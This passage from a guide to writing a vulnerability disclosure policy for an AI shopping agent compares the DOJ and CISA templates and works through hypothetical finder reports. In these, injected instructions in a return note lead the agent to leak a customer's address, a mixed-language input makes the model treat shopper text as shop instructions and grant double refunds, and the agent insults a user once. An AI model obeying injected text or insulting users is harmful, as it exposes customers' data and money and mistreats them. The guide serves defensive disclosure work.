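The compulsory list is short because a shopper who saw a stranger's address can describe what happened but probably can't name the model version.

> **Safe harbor.** If you make a good-faith effort to follow this policy, we authorize your research under the computer misuse laws that apply to our systems, and we waive any of our terms of service that forbid it. We won't sue you or report you to the police, even if you break a rule by accident. If our software suspends your test account, a person will review the decision within 2 working days. If someone else takes legal action against you, we'll confirm that we authorized your work. We can't make promises for Larkfield, the shops or prosecutors. If you aren't sure about a test, ask us first.

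The clause covers suspended accounts because a finder is far more likely to lose her account than to face a lawsuit.

> **Response times.** We'll acknowledge your report within 3 working days and give you a decision, with reasons, within 10. Once we confirm a flaw, we'll stop the harm within 2 working days, if necessary by switching off a feature. We'll then update you every 30 days until we close the report.

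Tamber promises to stop the harm by a certain date, since it can switch off refunds in an afternoon. It doesn't promise a date for finishing the repair because it can't predict how long that will take.

> **Publication.** You may publish as soon as we've fixed the flaw, or 45 days after your report if we haven't. We may ask once for up to 45 more days, and we'll tell you why. If we reject your report, you may publish immediately. We ask that you leave out shoppers' details. We'll never ask you to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

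A finder always knows the latest date she'll have to wait for, even if everyone at Tamber stops answering.

> **Flaws in the model.** If we think the flaw is in Osprey 3, we'll limit the harm on our side and send Larkfield the technical details within 2 working days of confirming it. We'll leave out your name unless you agree to share it. You may also contact Larkfield yourself.

Tamber takes these reports itself because a finder usually can't tell which company's part has failed.

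### The Justice Department's framework and CISA's template

Much of this structure comes from two US government documents about ordinary online systems. The Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) lists decisions for a company to make in four steps: designing the program, planning how to run it, drafting the policy and publicizing it. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* has finished wording, written for federal agencies under Directive 20-01. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* recommends the template as a starting point for other organizations too.

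Neither document mentions AI. In October 2024 the Department of Justice was "hard at work" on an update that would cover reports about AI systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. The department doesn't appear to have published the update.

| Part of the policy | Justice Department framework | CISA template | What Tamber has to add |
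|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ways to list systems, and a warning about suppliers' servers | Sample list that leaves out suppliers' systems | Larkfield's permission to test its model through the agent |
| Test rules | Options for limiting methods and access to sensitive data | Stop at the first proof or at any sensitive data | A test shop with invented data, and room for repeated attempts |
| Report contents | Form of proof, and an encrypted channel | Location, impact and steps to reproduce, with anonymous reports allowed | Model version, settings, full conversation, number of attempts and a rule for illegal content |
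| Safe harbor | Three sample promises | A finished authorization clause | A waiver of conflicting terms, and a review of suspended accounts |
| Response | A person who can say what the rules allow | Acknowledgment within 3 business days | Different times for attacks and bad behavior |
| Publication | A way to contact a coordination center | A "reasonable" wait, with no number | A date, and a route to the model provider |

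The framework is most useful for its guidance on what to do before launch. A company should name someone with the authority to say whether a test is allowed, and decide how it will treat accidental and malicious violations. Otherwise, Tamber would be making those decisions while an annoyed finder waited for an answer.

CISA's template is quicker to use, but it excludes vulnerabilities in suppliers' systems and refers finders to the supplier. Every message to Tamber's agent also goes to Osprey 3, so a strict reading would leave almost nothing to test. CISA also tells agencies not to list a supplier's system unless the supplier permits testing, so Tamber needs Larkfield's written agreement before it opens the test shop.

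The template requires a finder to stop testing once she has established that a vulnerability exists. One proof is usually enough for a website, but Tamber also wants to know how often an attack works. The draft therefore keeps the rule for real people's data but lets finders continue testing with invented data. The template also bans social engineering, or tricking people, for example with phishing messages. The obvious way to test whether an agent gives away refunds is to lie to it, so the draft bans tricking Tamber's staff but allows tricking its software.

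Proof is also harder to provide. When a policy forbids finders from saving data, the Justice Department suggests accepting a written description or a screenshot. But a screenshot can't show whether the model made up the answer, which was the consultant's difficulty with the Hartmann contract. If the finder reports the conversation ID, an engineer can check the logs and the finder doesn't need to copy anything. When Longpre and colleagues consulted AI developers about FLARE-AI, the developers similarly asked for a link to the session, preferably generated by the software.

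Other participants in that consultation asked for the "unknown" option, and academics pointed out that outsiders often can't tell whether training data or a system prompt caused a problem, so Tamber's form doesn't ask for the cause. Child-safety organizations recommended sending evidence of child abuse material only to specialist bodies, such as NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, and sending the developer a separate report that contains none of the material. Tamber's lawyer should decide in advance who may open a conversation that a finder has flagged as containing such material.

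The draft's acknowledgment time is close to common advice. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends acknowledging reports within two to three business days. The guide is a joint publication with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The sample policy in the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* allows five working days for a first response and aims for a triage decision within ten.

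Publishing after 45 days is sooner than the traditional 90, but CERT/CC generally aims for 45 as well. Anthropic is shortening the deadlines it gives other companies partly because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). The same risk applies to Tamber's product.

The disclose.io project also offers a free generator, Policymaker, which produces a policy, a safe harbor clause and a security.txt file (*Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*). The user enters the company's name, its reporting channels, where the policy will appear and, optionally, a publication timetable. Policymaker could save Tamber a good deal of safe harbor drafting. But none of these inputs is about a model, so Tamber would still have to write the test shop rules, the list of flaws and the route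 to Larkfield.

### A leak through a return note

Suppose three reports reach Tamber on Monday, March 1, 2027. In one, a finder has typed instructions into the return note on a test order, telling the agent to look up the shop's newest customer and include that customer's address in its next reply. When the finder asks about the return, the agent reads the note and gives out the address of another invented shopper. The attack works in 7 of 20 attempts.

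Tamber accepts the report as a data leak. A success rate of 35% is no reason for delay. Under the draft, however, the decision isn't due until March 15, and Tamber has until March 17 to stop the leak. It could keep every promise while real addresses leaked for 16 days. The policy needs another sentence:

> If your report suggests that the agent is exposing data or giving away money, we'll assess it within 2 working days.

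The decision is now due by Wednesday, March 3, and Tamber must stop the leak by Friday. It replies on Wednesday:

> Thank you. We reproduced the leak this morning and have switched off customer-record lookups in every shop. We're changing our software so the agent can open only the record of the shopper it's talking to. We're also checking our logs for earlier attacks. You may publish as soon as the change is live, or on April 15 if it isn't live by then and we haven't asked for more time.

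Even if another note fools the agent, the software won't give it the other record.

### One insult in 200 tries

Another finder asked the agent 200 times where her late parcel was, and in one reply it called her an idiot. The draft accepts reports of insults, but its limit of 100 messages a day would have forced her to spread the test over two days. It also commits Tamber to stopping the harm within two working days of confirming it, but Tamber could be certain of preventing an insult this rare only by switching off the whole agent.

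One insult in 200 tries is also weak evidence of the true rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. If the agent handles 10,000 similar conversations a day, that could mean anywhere from one insult to 280 a day. A rerun without an insult would prove little, so Tamber should use the conversation ID to confirm this report.

Like Transluce, Tamber treats this as a behavioral flaw and not as a vulnerability, since nobody can use it to attack anyone. Secrecy wouldn't protect shoppers here, so the finder doesn't have to wait to publish. Tamber raises the message limit to 1,000 a day and adds:

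> If the agent behaves badly but nobody could use the flaw in an attack, we'll give you a decision within 10 working days and review the flaw with similar reports each month. We won't promise a fix date, and you may publish immediately. If the behavior could physically hurt someone, we'll treat it as urgent.

The acknowledgment is due by March 4 and the decision by March 15, and the first monthly review takes place before the end of March. The reply reads:

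> Thank you. We found the insult in our logs. It isn't a security vulnerability, but the agent shouldn't have said it, so we're keeping your report open. We'll discuss it at our March review and test a filter on the agent's replies. You may publish whenever you like.

The policy needs the exception for physical harm because bad behavior can be dangerous without an attacker. If the agent told a shopper that two cleaning products were safe to mix when they weren't, Tamber shouldn't wait for the monthly review to address it.

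### A flaw in Larkfield's model

The last finder has discovered that a certain mixture of two languages makes Osprey 3 treat a shopper's message as an instruction from the shop. She used it to get two refunds for the same test order. A Tamber engineer sends the text to the model without Tamber's software and the model makes the same mistake, so the flaw is in the model.

Tamber accepts the report because its own refund software paid twice for one order, regardless of the model's output. A company that had copied CISA's exclusion of suppliers' systems might mistakenly send her to Larkfield and close the report. Tamber also adds a rule that total refunds can't exceed the price and sends the test text to Larkfield. The decision on the report is due by March 3, and the rule and the message by March 5.

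The draft fails at the next step. It lets the finder publish as soon as Tamber has fixed the flaw, which could be March 5, when other companies that use Osprey 3 might know nothing about it. It also doesn't say what happens if Larkfield never answers. The Justice Department's framework suggests having a process for contacting a coordination center when a vulnerability affects other organizations, and Tamber can use that here:

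> If the flaw lies in the model, you may describe our part of the problem once we've fixed it. Please keep the text that triggers the flaw private until Larkfield has dealt with it, or until 90 days after your report. If Larkfield doesn't answer us within 10 working days, we'll ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.

Tamber replies on March 5:

> Thank you for finding a flaw in Osprey 3 and another in our refund software. We've fixed ours, so the agent can no longer refund more than an order's price. We sent Larkfield your test text today, without your name, and we'll tell you by March 19 whether it has answered. You may write about our part now, but please hold back the test text until Larkfield has dealt with it or until May 30, whichever comes first.

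### The order of work for a small company

Tamber shouldn't publish all of this on the first day, because some of the promises depend on people and agreements it may not have yet.

| Step | What Tamber publishes | Who it needs | When to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | A report form, a mailbox and a security.txt file | An engineer to read reports every working day, and a deputy | Nobody covers holidays |
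| 2. Scope and safe harbor | What finders may test, accepted flaws, report contents and legal protection | An engineer to run the test shop, a lawyer, and whoever manages the Larkfield contract | Larkfield hasn't agreed to tests, or the test shop contains real data |
| 3. Dated commitments | Response times and publication dates | An on-call engineer, a manager who can switch off refunds, and someone to write to finders | Tamber hasn't met the times in practice |
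| 4. Payment, if wanted | Rewards and rules for disputes | A second person for triage, and someone to manage the budget | Reports are already waiting |

The contact comes first because the rest of the policy is useless if nobody reads the reports. Security researchers at Pen Test Partners found flaws in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot and began reporting them through its published disclosure program in mid-June 2025, but received no answer for weeks. After a colleague wrote on LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report because it had since outsourced the program and launched a new form, according to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, according to the researchers, a Eurostar security executive suggested their continued attempts to draw attention to the issue could be seen as blackmail.

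Tamber can guard against this with fairly little effort. Whenever it changes the reporting form or the company that runs it, it should keep the old address working, move open reports across and send a test report through each route. Staff who deal with finders should also know that a second or third reminder isn't a threat.

The reporting mailbox should be separate from customer support. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* summarizes the 2026 joint guide's warning that support staff may overlook vulnerability reports or accidentally disclose them. If Tamber uses its own agent to answer support mail, a prompt injection report sent there would also deliver the attack text to the agent.

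If Tamber published only a contact, finders would be as unsure as the consultant was about what they may test, so Tamber should aim to publish its scope and safe harbor within weeks. Under the joint guide, a company can also use an outside coordinator, such as CISA, to supplement or replace its own program (WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026)). A coordinator could help Tamber with a finder or supplier who has stopped answering, but Tamber's engineers would still have to reproduce and fix the flaw.

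If Tamber uses HackerOne, it should also finish defining its scope before it turns on the AI Research Safe Harbor, because only HackerOne staff can turn that option off.

Tamber can work to the draft's response times privately before promising them. After perhaps ten reports, or three months if few arrive, it will know whether it can keep them. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) describes the agency's own target times as a way to measure performance, not as compulsory repair dates, and notes that deadlines can lead to rushed fixes. Tamber should not commit to stopping a leak within two working days until a named manager has agreed to switch off refunds when necessary, including on a Friday before a sale.

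Payment comes last because it could bring in more reports than Tamber can handle, as the trouble at curl and GitHub suggests. Valid reports can be a burden too. *Policy Pulse* notes that Anthropic's Glasswing program had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects by July 2026. Reviewers confirmed about 91% of those they checked, yet some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

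If Tamber decides to pay for reports, it should start with flaws that expose data or money. Paying for every insult the agent produces would mostly encourage people to send it many more messages.
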